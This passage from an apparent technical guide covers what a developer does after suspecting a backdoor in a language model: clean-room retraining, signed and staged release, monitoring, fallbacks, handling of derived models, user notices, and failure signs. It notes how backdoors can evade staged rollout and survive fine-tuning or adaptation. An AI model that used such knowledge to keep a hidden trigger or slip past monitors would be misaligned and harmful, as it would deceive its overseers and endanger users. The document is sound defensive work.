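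The third reply is the most relevant to retraining. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers an attacker who can influence the model only through the labels of poisoned examples. If training on those examples teaches the model to recognise triggers, a defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same training and learn the same rule. The attacker therefore cannot plant a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, no backdoor both worked and resisted reconstruction.

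Kaneko assumes that the defender already has representative triggered inputs, which most investigations lack. The result concerns working out the trigger rule rather than detecting a backdoor, but it does suggest that the strongest ways of hiding a backdoor require control over the random numbers, the code or the weights. A clean room can protect all three, and testing alone can't make up for leaving them exposed. Goldwasser and colleagues propose that the verifier supply the random numbers, so an outside auditor could choose the seed for the retraining.

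### Sign-off and staged release

No public account describes how a developer returned a retrained model to service after a suspected backdoor, so the following steps are inferred from how developers release ordinary software.

Someone outside the training team who has the authority to refuse signs the release. The signed release contains the hash of the tested weights, the results of the tests and positive controls, and every known gap. If anyone then fine-tunes or compresses the model, the hash changes and the new version needs its own tests.

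The developer releases the model in stages, perhaps first to its own staff, then to 1% of users, then to 10%, and limits the model's access to tools at the start. Staged release is good at exposing ordinary faults but not backdoors. If a trigger appears in one conversation in a million, a stage of 100,000 conversations has about a 10% chance of including it. An attacker can also wait to use the trigger until everyone has the new model.

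Monitoring should look for harmful results as well as triggers, for example by checking for security flaws in code the model writes. An alert for the old trigger is useful even if the new model ignores the trigger, because the person typing it may be the attacker checking whether the backdoor still works. Any AI model used for monitoring must be unrelated to the suspect model.

The developer needs a safe fallback in case the retrained model fails after release. A normal rollback would restore the previous version, but here that is the suspect model. The developer could instead switch to an older model from before the last trusted point, use another developer's model, or shut the service down temporarily. The team should rehearse the switch before release.

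### Descendants of the suspect model

After the developer replaces the suspect model, models derived from it remain in use. The developer should use the model registry, customer records and download logs to list these models, and withdraw or restrict each one until someone has examined it.

| Descendant | How it might carry the backdoor | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed copy | It has nearly the same weights | Replace with a copy of the new model |
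| Fine-tuned model | Backdoors can survive further training | Repeat the fine-tuning on the new model, after checking the data |
| LoRA add-on | Its training compensated for the suspect model's weights | Train it again on the new model |
| Distilled model | It learned from the suspect model's answers or probabilities | Train it again with another teacher |
| Merged model | Part of its weights came from the suspect model | Rebuild without that part |
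| Filter or reward model built from it | It can influence other models' training | Replace first, then review the data it selected or scored |

Even if a model passes its tests, models adapted from it may still be unsafe. In BadBone, the poisoned model behaved normally until the victim adapted it, so an adapted model can be more dangerous than the model it came from.

If the developer published the weights, it can't recall them. It can publish the hashes of the affected files and ask hosting sites to mark or remove them, but modified copies will have different hashes. Customers who made their own versions need to know which release they started from, since they may be the only ones with the data to rebuild them.

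### What users are told

Users need to know which versions were affected, when those versions were available, what the developer suspects they did, and what to do about it. For example, if a coding model may have inserted security flaws, users should review the code it wrote during that period, because replacing the model doesn't repair the code.

The notice should separate what the team found from what it couldn't check. For example, it can say "We found no activation in 3,000 tests of the known trigger", but the evidence doesn't support saying "the new model has no backdoors". If the developer knows a working trigger, it should share the trigger privately with customers who need to test their own models, but delay publication while vulnerable copies remain in use.

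### Signs that the procedure failed

Some findings should stop the release or, if the model is already in use, start the rollback:

- **The old trigger raises the rate of bad behaviour in the new model.** The two models probably share poisoned data, altered code or another tampered part. Training again with the same materials would probably reproduce the fault.
- **The testers miss the positive controls.** The model may be clean, but the tests haven't shown it. The team needs better tests before it needs another model.
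- **The released weights have a different hash from the tested ones.** Someone changed or replaced the model after the tests, even if the reason was innocent.
- **An auditor's replay disagrees with the training record.** The team has to find the first step that differs and explain it.
- **New evidence moves the last trusted point back.** If the investigation shows that the intruder arrived in November instead of March, any data or code approved because it predated March needs checking again.
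- **The suspect model turns up in the clean room's history.** The team has to redo whatever the model contributed and anything that depended on it.
- **Users report the same strange behaviour after release.** Even one report deserves a test with the original conversation.
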